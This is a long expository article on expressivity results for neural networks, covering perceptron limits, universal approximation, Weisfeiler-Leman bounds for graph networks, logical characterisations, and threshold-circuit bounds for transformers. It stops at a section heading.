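# Expressivity results as a way of judging neural architectures

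## What an expressivity result says, and what it leaves out

Expressivity, in the theory of neural networks, is the range of functions that a network of a given design could compute if its adjustable numbers took the right values. Theorists have studied it since the 1960s. Researchers cite their results to compare designs, most often those for graphs (such as molecules, with atoms as nodes) and sequences (such as text). Using the results this way means inferring how well a trained network will perform from what its design can represent, and that inference needs premises that the theorems do not supply.

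A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on to further units. The *architecture* is everything that stays fixed when the weights change, such as the number of units and the connections between them. *Training* sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which starts from random weights, measures the network's error on a set of examples, and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. So an architecture corresponds to a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and a trained network is one member of that family.

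An architecture's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some choice of weights. Its *separation power* is the set of pairs of inputs to which it can give different outputs under some choice of weights. An *upper bound* is a proven limit on what an architecture can do, and a *lower bound* is a proven minimum. A true bound can still be *loose*, either because it is far from what the architecture can do or because it holds only under assumptions that real networks break.

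These definitions don't cover examples or how to find the weights, but two other properties do. *Learnability* is whether standard training finds weights that compute a given function, with feasible data and time. *Generalisation* is performance on inputs that did not appear in training. Even a problem with only four possible inputs can show how far these properties can diverge.

### XOR by hand

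XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The simplest unit that might compute it is a linear threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ and 0 otherwise. Here x₁ and x₂ are the input bits, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and θ the threshold. Each possible input puts one condition on these numbers:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
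| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. The last row requires the opposite, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, did this calculation for XOR's complement and then gave a second proof that extends to larger problems. Swapping XOR's two inputs does not change the answer, so a unit that computes XOR would still compute it if both weights were replaced by their average γ. Its weighted sum would then depend only on s, the number of ones in the input, and γs − θ is a straight line in s. XOR requires that line to be above zero at s = 1 but not at s = 0 or s = 2, which is impossible for a straight line.

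Adding one hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between the inputs and the output, makes it possible to compute XOR. In one such network, the first hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0, and the second when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0. If neither input is 1, both hidden units output 0, and so does the network. If one input is 1, only the first hidden unit outputs 1, so the network outputs 1. If both inputs are 1, both hidden units output 1, their difference is 0, and the network outputs 0.

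The impossibility proof gives an upper bound on what a single unit can compute, and the construction gives a lower bound on what networks with a hidden layer can compute. A single unit can still compute 14 of the 16 functions of two bits. It also has complete separation power, meaning that for any two of the four inputs, some choice of weights and threshold gives them different outputs. For example, setting w₁ to 1 and both w₂ and θ to 0 separates (1,0) from (0,1). An architecture can therefore separate every pair of inputs and still be unable to compute some function of them.

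Expressivity also doesn't determine how well a network generalises. Suppose a network fits training examples that cover only the first three rows of the table. By the inequality above, a single unit must then output 1 on the input (1,1), so it computes OR. A network with a hidden layer can fit the same three rows and output either 0 or 1 on the fourth. The single unit is therefore the safer choice if the function behind the examples is OR, but it is sure to fail if the function is XOR, where the network with a hidden layer might succeed, depending on which weights training finds.

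*Parity* extends XOR to n bits, with an output of 1 if the number of ones is odd. The hidden-layer construction extends too. It uses n hidden units, numbered from 0 to n − 1, where unit j outputs 1 when the input contains more than j ones. The output layer gives these units alternating weights of +1 and −1. If the input contains s ones, the first s hidden units output 1, and their alternating sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. So n hidden units can represent parity, although finding suitable weights by gradient descent is much harder.

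### Perceptrons

The first large study of what networks can represent concerned the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed in the late 1950s. It applies a fixed set of yes/no tests to a picture, each depending on some of the picture's points. It then multiplies the answers by weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only these weights.

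For perceptrons, there seemed to be a good reason to care most about representation. A convergence theorem guarantees that the standard training rule will find suitable weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert gave this as a motive for their work. Since so much was known about how well perceptrons could learn, they thought the interesting question was what perceptrons could represent, and they found almost nothing on it in the large perceptron literature.

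In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert used "repertoire" for the set of functions a perceptron can compute across all settings of its weights, which is expressivity in the sense used here. They saw that this concept is uninformative unless the perceptron's tests are restricted, because one of the tests could be the desired function itself. So they restricted the tests either by diameter (each test depends on points within a small region) or by order (each test depends on at most k points, wherever they lie).

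Their best-known theorem concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all one piece. The proof for diameter-limited perceptrons uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any test to cover both. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. If a perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, changing either end must raise its sum past the threshold. Since no test covers both ends, changing both adds the two increases together, so the sum is even higher and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of a figure in place of two bits.

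Perceptrons of limited order cannot compute connectedness either. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a chapter-by-chapter account of the book's mathematics, restates the result that the necessary order grows at least as fast as the cube root of n, the number of points in the picture. Parity needs order n. Averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points, as with XOR, turns the sum for a perceptron of order k into a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of ones. Parity requires that polynomial to change sign n times, so k must equal n, and at least one test must depend on all the points. Convexity, surprisingly, needs only order 3, because it is enough to check for each pair of points in the figure that their midpoint is in the figure too.

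All of these theorems concern fixed, restricted tests followed by one layer of adjustable weights, but many readers drew broader conclusions that the proofs don't support. According to the university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the theorem that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR became the belief that neural networks cannot, and the theorem about connectedness became the belief that networks are useless for vision. Yet the hidden-layer solution to parity given above comes from Minsky and Papert's own 1967 paper. The broader conclusions did have some basis in their opinions. They doubted that hidden layers would help much with deeper geometric properties, and conjectured that connectedness would need an enormous number of hidden units. In the book, as Liu quotes it, they spoke of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research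 problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

In *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood that later network research has missed, and considers it the wrong question whether their book killed perceptron research. One possible answer is their caution about the kind of result they proved. They point out in the book's introduction that being able to represent a function is no use if the weights it needs are absurdly large. For example, a perceptron can compute parity using tests that check whether every point in a given set is black, but the largest weight has to exceed 2ⁿ if the sum is to clear the threshold by a fixed margin. By their 1967 estimate, storing all the weights takes twice the space of listing the figures the machine should accept.

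They were equally sceptical about the convergence theorem. A real machine has finitely many possible settings, so trying every one would also find the right weights eventually, and training should be judged by how much faster it is than that. The theorem does limit the number of corrections training makes, which Liu gives as at most (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is here the margin by which the best weights, scaled to length one, separate the two classes. When the margin is tiny, this limit is so large that the guarantee is of little use. So even for the one kind of network where representable implies learnable, the implication was a poor guide to practice.

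### Universal approximation

Twenty years later the central result was positive. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer whose units apply a continuous sigmoidal function σ, meaning one that tends to 1 for large positive sums and to 0 for large negative ones. Such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N),

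where N is the number of hidden units, x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the α, y and θ are weights. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on such inputs and every ε > 0, there is a G of this form with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x. In the same year Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem for sigmoidal functions that never decrease. The version in the encyclopedia article *Universal approximation theorem* covers any continuous, bounded function that is not constant.

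The theorem puts no limit on N or on the size of the weights, as Cybenko notes. With enough hidden units, a network on binary inputs can act as a lookup table, where each input that should produce a 1 has its own hidden unit that responds only to that input. Such a network can represent any function of the bits, but parity on 20 bits needs 524,288 hidden units this way, compared with 20 in the construction above.

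The proof also does not produce any weights. Cybenko supposes that such networks cannot approximate some continuous function, then shows that this would require a measure that is both zero and nonzero. Constructive proofs by other mathematicians start from the function f itself, whereas training has only a finite set of examples. The theorem does not establish how many examples are needed to determine f. For classification, Cybenko can make the region of misclassified inputs as small as one likes, but cannot guarantee where it lies.

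*Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online *Notebooks*, arranges the possible claims about a class of models in eight steps. The first is that the class can represent the true function exactly, and the second is that it can approximate the function arbitrarily closely, as in universal approximation. Later steps include the claims that the best fit to finite data approaches the true function as the data grow, that some algorithm can find that fit, and that a tractable algorithm can. The last is that gradient descent does so. Proving the second step leaves the six later steps open.

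Universal approximation also cannot rank architectures that all have the property, so theorists compare how large a network each architecture needs to approximate the same function. *The role of depth* (2022), a set of NYU Tandon course notes, presents a theorem by Matus Telgarsky about networks of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with 0 if it is negative. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces. Adding units within a layer only adds to the number of pieces, but stacking layers can multiply it, so a network three units wide and 2L layers deep can compute a sawtooth function with 2ᴸ pieces. Telgarsky used this to find functions that deep, narrow networks compute exactly, but that much shallower networks approximate with an average error of at least 1/32 unless they have a vast number of units.

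Results like this distinguish between architectures, but their hard examples can be fragile. A little noise in the weights of the sawtooth network destroys most of its pieces, according to NYU Tandon, and it is not obvious why training would find such precise weights. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) object that many earlier results assume unrealistic shapes, such as exponentially wide layers, or compare networks on a single chosen function. They instead measured how much a curve of inputs lengthens as it passes through the layers of a random network, and found that its length grows exponentially with depth. Training shortened the curve when the initial weights were large and lengthened it when they were small, so how much of its expressivity a network uses depends partly on training.

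Another way to break the tie is to study architectures that are not universal. Minsky and Papert gave an early example. If two figures contain the same number of squares, and the same number of pairs of squares at every distance and direction from each other, a perceptron of order 2 whose weights do not depend on position must give both figures the same output, whatever those weights are. Graph networks face a similar constraint, because their output should not depend on the order in which the nodes are numbered. The standard measure of their separation power is the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a colouring procedure.

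## Telling graphs apart: the Weisfeiler-Leman test and its logic

A graph network receives a graph whose nodes carry lists of numbers called features. In a molecule, an atom's features might encode its element. If the data contain nothing about individual nodes, every node can start with the same features. Most graph networks then use *message passing*, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector from the vectors of its neighbours. If hₜ(v) is the vector of node v after t layers, and h₀(v) holds its features, then

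hₜ(v) = COMBINE(hₜ₋₁(v), AGGREGATE{{hₜ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v}}).

The double braces denote a *multiset*, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count. AGGREGATE might take the sum, mean or maximum of the neighbours' vectors, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. Both can contain weights and can differ between layers, but every node in a layer uses the same functions. To produce one output for the whole graph, the network applies a *readout* function to the multiset of final node vectors. None of these steps depends on how the nodes are numbered, so renumbering the nodes cannot change the output.

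### The colouring test

Two graphs are *isomorphic* if one can match their nodes one to one so that features agree and neighbours correspond to neighbours. A network with perfect separation power would give different outputs to any two graphs that are not isomorphic. In 1968 Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published a fast procedure that often detects such pairs. Its simplest version, 1-WL, runs on both graphs at once:

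1. Give each node a starting colour c₀(v) that depends only on its features.
2. In each round, compute cₜ(v) = HASH(cₜ₋₁(v), {{cₜ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v}}), where HASH assigns a different new colour to every different input.
3. After each round, count the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the round produced no more colours than there were before, stop without a verdict.

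The test never tells isomorphic graphs apart, because they always have the same color counts, but it can fail to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart when their counts match.

The test cannot distinguish a graph made of two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes when neither has node features, even though only the first is disconnected and contains triangles. All 12 nodes start with colour A. Every node has exactly two neighbours, so in the first round the input to HASH is (A, {{A, A}}) for all of them, and they all receive the same new colour, B. In the second round the input is (B, {{B, B}}) everywhere, and all nodes continue to share one colour in every later round.

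The same argument covers any two graphs of equal size in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives two chemical examples, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have 20 carbon atoms, each with three carbon neighbours. He also gives a pair in which the nodes do not all have the same number of neighbours: decalin, which consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl, which consists of two five-membered rings with a bond between them. Leave out the hydrogen atoms, and each molecule has ten carbons and eleven bonds. The first round of 1-WL singles out the two carbons that have three neighbours. The second round splits the other eight according to whether they are next to one of those two. After that, the colours are stable:

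| Colour | Number of carbons in each molecule | Colours of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | junction, near, near |
| Near | 4 | junction, far |
| Far | 4 | near, far |

The table is the same for both molecules, so 1-WL cannot separate them. Labelling the atoms as carbon does not help, and adding the hydrogens does not either, because in both molecules each junction carbon has one hydrogen and every other carbon has two. A feature that gives the size of the smallest ring containing each atom would separate them.

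Such failures are exceptions. Zopf (2022) notes in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* that 1-WL separates all non-isomorphic trees (connected graphs without rings), and that the share of random graphs it fails to identify tends to zero as the graphs grow. Zopf found that 1-WL identifies nearly every graph in most of the standard datasets.

### Why message passing separates no more than 1-WL

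The formulas for hₜ and cₜ have the same form. This similarity is the basis of the central theorem about graph networks, that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that 1-WL cannot. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) proved this theorem independently.

The proof shows that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds must have the same vector after t layers, whatever the weights. This is true at the start, because both colours and vectors come from the features. Suppose it is true after t − 1 rounds, and that u and v have the same colour after round t. HASH gives different inputs different colours, so u and v had the same colour in the previous round, and their neighbours' colours formed the same multiset. By assumption, u and v also had the same vector at that point,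 and their neighbours' vectors formed the same multiset. AGGREGATE and COMBINE therefore receive identical inputs for both nodes and return identical outputs, so the claim holds after every round. If two graphs have the same colour counts, they also have the same multiset of final vectors, so the readout gives the same output for both.

The limit holds for a network of any size, however training sets its weights, so neither wider layers nor more data can get around it. It depends on the features and the form of the update, so a designer who wants the network to tell more graphs apart has to change one of those.

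The bound also applies to individual nodes. Morris and colleagues point out that in a graph made of a triangle and a separate ring of four nodes, every node gets the same vector, although only three of them are in a triangle. So message-passing networks without informative features cannot count triangles, a common measure in social network analysis.

### Networks that reach the limit

Many common designs have less separation power than 1-WL. A network that averages its neighbours' vectors cannot distinguish a node with one red and one green neighbour from a node with two of each. One that takes the maximum cannot distinguish two red neighbours from three. When all nodes start with the same features, both kinds of network give all nodes the same vector within each layer, so they cannot detect differences in the number of neighbours.

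Xu and colleagues proved that a network with enough layers matches 1-WL if AGGREGATE, COMBINE and the readout are all *injective*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The network's layers then do the same job as HASH. They used sums to show that such functions exist. If the possible features are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no node has ten or more neighbours, a multiset of neighbours' features can be encoded by replacing each feature i with 10⁻ⁱ and adding the results. Three neighbours with feature 1 and two with feature 2 give 0.32. Each digit is the count of one feature, so the sum determines the whole multiset. The general proof replaces 10 with any number larger than the largest neighbourhood.

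Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) builds on this result:

hₜ(v) = MLPₜ((1 + εₜ)·hₜ₋₁(v) + the sum of hₜ₋₁(u) over the neighbours u of v).

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary network with at least one hidden layer, and by universal approximation it can approximate the coding function that the proof needs. The factor 1 + ε marks the node's own contribution, which can never be confused with a neighbour's if ε is irrational. The hidden layer is necessary. If a network instead multiplies each neighbour's value by a weight and applies ReLU, with no hidden layer or added constant, five neighbours with value 1 always give the same sum as two neighbours with values 2 and 3.

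The theorem requires that there be only countably many possible features and that neighbourhoods have a maximum size. It also requires outputs to differ, but not by a usable amount. In the decimal code, feature number 50 contributes 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Minsky and Papert raised the same kind of problem about enormous weights. Giving each feature its own coordinate avoids it, but the vectors then need as many coordinates as there are features. Xu and colleagues left open how far apart the vectors of a trained network lie.

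Morris and colleagues reached the limit with a simpler network, which sums and then applies ReLU. For any given graph, they constructed weights that make this network reproduce the colours of 1-WL. The weights depend on the graph, and the vectors can need up to twice as many coordinates as the graph has nodes. So "as powerful as 1-WL" can mean that one set of weights works for a whole family of graphs, or only that each graph has some weights that work for it.

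Xu and colleagues then compared GIN with weaker variants on nine graph classification datasets. GIN fitted the training data almost perfectly, while variants that used means, maxima or no hidden layer fell well short on many of the datasets. The clearest case was two datasets of Reddit discussion threads in which all nodes had the same features. The theory predicts that averaging networks learn nothing from such data, and they scored 50% on the dataset with two classes and 20% on the one with five, the same as guessing. GIN scored 92.4% and 57.5%.

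The other results fit the theory less well. With each node's number of neighbours added as a feature, an averaging network could in principle recover the sums, but it reached only 71.2% and 41.3%. On the seven remaining datasets, GIN's lead in test accuracy over GCN, a popular averaging network, was less than four percentage points, and on one of them another averaging network beat GIN. An averaging network loses little when features rarely repeat among a node's neighbours, because the mean then carries as much information as the sum. The ranking therefore predicted a large difference only where the weaker architecture could not separate the graphs at all.

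### Higher levels and their cost

A stronger test, k-WL, colours every ordered list of k nodes, called a k-tuple, instead of single nodes, for a chosen k. Two tuples start with the same colour if their nodes have matching features and matching edges, position by position. In each round, k-WL replaces the node in a tuple's first position with every node of the graph in turn and collects the colours of the resulting tuples in a multiset. It does the same for every other position. The tuple's old colour and these k multisets determine its new colour.

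3-WL distinguishes the two triangles from the six-node ring before the first round, since only the triangles contain triples in which all three nodes are neighbours. Decalin and bicyclopentyl have no such triples, but 3-WL can tell them apart by distances, which it works out by combining shorter paths into longer ones. Bicyclopentyl has four pairs of carbons that are five bonds apart, and decalin has only two.

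Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman showed in 1992 that the hierarchy of k-WL tests has no highest level. The levels k = 1 and k = 2 are equally powerful, and each later level separates some pairs of graphs that the one below cannot. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) restates the result that, for every k from 2 upwards, k-WL cannot tell apart some non-isomorphic graphs whose size grows only in proportion to k. Some authors number the levels differently. The "folklore" version of k-WL has the power of ordinary (k + 1)-WL, so a claim that a network matches "2-WL" can refer to either version.

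Researchers have built networks for the higher levels. The k-GNNs of Morris and colleagues pass messages between sets of k nodes, where two sets are neighbours if they share all but one node. These networks have the same power as a version of k-WL that colours sets rather than tuples. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes another family, which stores a vector for every k-tuple and has the same power as k-WL. It also describes a more efficient variant that reaches the power of 3-WL.

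A graph with n nodes has nᵏ tuples, so a molecule with 30 atoms has 27,000 triples and a discussion thread with 500 users has 125 million. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), this growth confines all levels above the first to small graphs. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (Morris and Rattan, 2019) proposed tests that use only some of the tuples that k-WL uses in each update. This made the computation much faster and reduced overfitting, and one of the tests can separate more graphs than k-WL.

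The more expressive networks are practical for small molecules. Morris and colleagues trained their networks to predict 12 physical properties of about 133,000 molecules, combining level 1 with level 2, level 3 or both. The best combination for each property had, on average, a 54% lower error than their message-passing network. The error in internal energy fell by more than 90%, but the message-passing network was best for one electronic property. The combined networks had more weights, but adding layers to the message-passing network to match did not improve it, so size probably does not explain the gains. This does not show that the gains came from separating molecules that 1-WL confuses.

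### From separating graphs to computing functions

The results so far concern separation power, but a task usually requires computing a function. Separation power is not always enough for that, since the single threshold unit can separate any two inputs of XOR but cannot compute XOR. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* that adding a few layers removes this difference for graphs.

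They fix the number of nodes n and, in the simplest case, allow finitely many features. They then consider a class of *invariant* functions on such graphs, meaning functions whose output doesn't change when the nodes are renumbered. The class separates all pairs if, for any two non-isomorphic graphs, some function in the class gives them different outputs. It approximates all invariant functions if it can come arbitrarily close to each of them on every graph, as in universal approximation.

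Approximation implies separation. Given two non-isomorphic graphs G and G′, let f be 1 on every graph isomorphic to G and 0 on all others. A function within 0.1 of f outputs at least 0.9 on G and at most 0.1 on G′, so it separates them.

For the other direction, take a graph G. For each graph G′ that is not isomorphic to G, choose a function h in the class that separates the two. On an input graph X, |h(X) − h(G)| is 0 if X is G and positive if X is G′. Adding these terms over all G′ gives a function d(X) that is 0 exactly when X is isomorphic to G. Since there are finitely many graphs, d has a smallest positive value δ, and ReLU(1 − d(X)/δ) is 1 on G and 0 on every non-isomorphic graph. Multiplying this expression by f(G) and summing over one G from each isomorphism class gives f. Two extra layers of ReLU units are enough, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

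With continuous features, the theorem still holds if the features stay within a closed, bounded range and the functions in the class are continuous, but it then requires three extra layers.

The construction is again a lookup table, with one detector for every graph the network might receive. There are about 12 million non-isomorphic graphs with ten nodes, even without features. The theorem also allows a different function h, with different weights, for each pair of graphs, and the final network has to contain all of these functions. The theorem therefore connects two kinds of representation without showing that a network of practical size can achieve either.

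Message-passing networks do not separate all pairs of graphs, so by this equivalence there are functions they cannot approximate, such as the number of triangles. A message-passing network must give the same output for a graph made of two separate triangles as for a six-node ring, which contains none, so its estimate is off by at least 1 on one of them. Chen and colleagues also use the ability to separate graphs to compare architectures that are not universal. Each architecture divides the set of graphs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and one architecture is at least as powerful as another if its division is at least as fine. Some architectures are incomparable by this standard, because each can separate pairs that the other cannot.

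### Which properties of nodes a network can compute

Chen and colleagues fix the number of nodes, so the weights may change with the size of the graph. In practice, one network with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers has to handle graphs of many sizes. Logic can be used to describe what such a network can compute.

In first-order logic, one builds statements about nodes from basic facts, such as Red(x) for "x is red" and E(x, y) for "x and y are neighbours". The connecting words are "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), together with quantifiers such as ∃y, "there is a node y such that". A formula about one node x is a yes/no property of nodes. The logic C2 allows only two variables, x and y, but adds counting quantifiers: ∃≥N y means "there are at least N nodes y such that". For example,

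γ(x) = Red(x) ∧ ∃y (¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x)))

holds if x is red and some node that is not a neighbour of x has at least two blue neighbours. The inner quantifier reuses the variable x for the blue nodes, so two variables are enough.

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that two nodes of a graph keep the same colour through every round of 1-WL exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas. A round of 1-WL counts a node's neighbours by colour, and expressing that count takes one variable for the node, one for its neighbours, and a counting quantifier. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) showed that message-passing networks cannot compute every property in C2, even though they can match 1-WL.

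Their counterexample is the property "x is red, and there is a green node somewhere in the graph". In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the first node does not have this property, but it does if the last node is changed to green. A network with L layers computes the same vector for the first node in both chains, because information travels at most one step per layer and the last node is L + 1 steps away. The network therefore misclassifies the first node in one of the chains. Adding layers does not solve the problem, because the green node might be in a disconnected part of the graph. The theorem about 1-WL compares nodes within one graph, where the presence of a green node is the same for all of them and so cannot distinguish them, but a network that classifies nodes in many graphs has to detect it.

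*Graded modal logic* is the part of C2 in which every quantifier is restricted to neighbours. Its formulas are built from colours using "not", "and" and ∃≥N y (E(x, y) ∧ φ(y)), which means that at least N neighbours of x satisfy φ. It can express "red with at least one blue neighbour" but not γ. Barceló and colleagues proved that a message-passing network can compute a first-order property of nodes if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

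In the constructive half of the proof, each coordinate of a node's vector records whether one part of the formula is true for that node, as 1 or 0. The network uses the function clip(z), which replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. "Not a" becomes clip(1 − a), and "a and b" becomes clip(a + b − 1). For "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", the network adds up the neighbours' φ-coordinates and computes clip(sum − N + 1). The number of layers depends on the formula and not on the graph, so one set of weights works for every graph. The other half of the proof holds for any choice of AGGREGATE and COMBINE. The theorem covers only first-order properties. A message-passing network can also check whether a node has more red than blue neighbours by comparing two sums, but no first-order formula can express this for neighbourhoods of every size.

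Barceló and colleagues then added a readout to each layer, so that every node also receives a summary of all the nodes in the graph. To compute γ, such a network first marks the nodes with at least two blue neighbours. Each node then counts its marked neighbours, and the readout counts the marked nodes in the whole graph. A red node satisfies γ if it has fewer marked neighbours than there are marked nodes in the graph. Using the same idea, they proved that networks with readouts can compute every property in C2. They left open whether C2 contains all the first-order properties that these networks can compute. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) showed in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that it does not.

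The 2020 paper also tested whether training finds these functions. The researchers trained networks on 5,000 artificial graphs to recognize the property "x is red, and there is a blue node somewhere". A network with a single readout layer classified every node correctly, even in graphs larger than the training graphs. On chains, seven-layer message-passing networks without readouts reached only about 89% even on the training data, where always answering "no" would have scored about 80%. The theorems had predicted this difference. On a real dataset of protein interactions, however, readouts did not help. Plain networks scored 97.5 on F1 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100), and networks with readouts scored 95.4.

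The remaining tests used three properties, each after the first defined in terms of the one before. A node satisfies α₁ if the number of blue nodes that are not its neighbours lies within a certain range. It satisfies α₂ if the number of non-neighbours satisfying α₁ lies within a certain range, and α₃ is defined from α₂ in the same way. All three are in C2, so for each one there is a network with readouts that computes it exactly. Networks with readouts learned α₁ perfectly, but the best of them reached only 90% accuracy on the training data for α₂ and 82% for α₃, where a guess would be right about half the time. Using more than three layers did not help significantly.

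## Recognising sequences: circuit classes, state tracking and recall

The limits on graph networks come from symmetry, because renumbering the nodes must not change the output. Text has a definite order, so the limits on text models have other causes. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, performs only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is. A recurrent network reads the text one word at a time, but has only a fixed amount of memory.

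To turn these observations into theorems, researchers treat a model as a recogniser of a *formal language*, which is a set of strings of tokens from a finite alphabet. For example, the bit strings with an odd number of ones form a formal language, and recognising it is the parity problem. The model's last unit turns its final vector into a probability, and the model accepts the string if that probability is at least ½. The model recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language. Language models normally predict the next token instead, but that can require the same computation. For example, if a Python program ends with a line that states the value of a variable, predicting that value means working out what the program did.

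A bound of this kind has to cover inputs of every length. If length is capped, there are only finitely many strings, so a large enough lookup table can recognise any language and the differences between easy and hard languages disappear. Real models do have a maximum length, but Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) that it keeps growing, and that it had reached 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo. This only partly justifies ignoring the maximum, since a theorem about all lengths does not determine the length at which a given network starts to fail.

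### TC0 and NC1

The bounds for transformers compare them with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each computing a simple function of bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the computation takes if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a *family* of circuits, one for each input length n.

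*TC0* contains the languages that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise using NOT gates and AND, OR and MAJORITY gates with any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. *NC1* contains the languages that circuits with at most two inputs per gate can recognise with depth proportional to log n. Such circuits need only polynomial size, because a tree of two-input gates with depth c·log₂n has at most about nᶜ gates.

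Parity belongs to both classes. A circuit of two-input gates can XOR neighbouring bits, then neighbouring results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. A threshold circuit can instead use the hidden layer from the parity network described earlier, where unit j checks whether the input contains more than j ones. Comparing adjacent units gives the exact number of ones, and a final OR gate checks whether that number is odd. The threshold circuit has the same depth for every n. TC0 also contains sorting, multiplication and division.

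Every language in TC0 is in NC1. Whether NC1 contains anything more is an open question, and most complexity theorists believe that it does.

If a circuit family may contain an unrelated circuit for each length, it can recognise even undecidable languages, such as the strings of n ones for which the n-th computer program eventually halts. Each circuit then only has to output one fixed bit. *Uniformity* rules this out by requiring that a simple procedure can generate the n-th circuit. Like message-passing networks, uniform TC0 can be described in logic. The description uses first-order statements about positions in the string, with an added quantifier "for at least half of the positions" and a way to look up the binary digits of a position's number.

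### From a transformer to a threshold circuit

A transformer starts with one vector for each token, which encodes the token and its position. A fixed number of layers then update these vectors. For each position, the *attention* part of a layer computes a score for every position (in language models, only for itself and earlier ones) by taking the dot product of the first position's *query* vector and the second's *key* vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the attention output is the weighted sum of the positions' *value* vectors. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer then transforms each position's vector separately.

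In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that uniform constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have O(log n) bits on inputs of length n. Without a limit on precision, a single number could store the whole input. A constant number of bits would be too restrictive, because attention spread evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough.

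Two facts explain why the simulation works. The first is that a small circuit can compute any function of O(log n) bits. An input of c·log₂n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a circuit can hold a table with one entry for each. Such tables can compute the scores, the exponentials and division in softmax, and the feed-forward network, because each of these operates on a fixed number of short numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also requires the feed-forward network to use only memory proportional to the length of its input, which makes the tables easy to generate.

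The second fact is that threshold gates can compute the sums over all n positions in attention, which involve too many bits for a table. Shifting and rescaling can make the terms non-negative whole numbers. For every possible total m, one threshold gate checks whether the sum is at least m, counting a binary digit worth 2ⁱ as 2ⁱ separate inputs. The total is m if the gate for m outputs 1 and the gate for m + 1 outputs 0. Because numbers with O(log n) bits are at most polynomially large, the circuit needs only polynomially many gates. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a constant number of circuit levels, and because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

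Like the 1-WL bound, the TC0 bound holds for every setting of the weights, but it is only an upper bound, and some versions of attention fall well short of it. Strobl and colleagues report that if each attention head attends to just one position, the transformer stays within AC0, which is TC0 without MAJORITY gates, and cannot compute parity, although softmax attention can represent it. The TC0 bound depends almost entirely on how much transformers compute in parallel, so Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any equally parallel architecture has similar limits.

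### Tracking five objects

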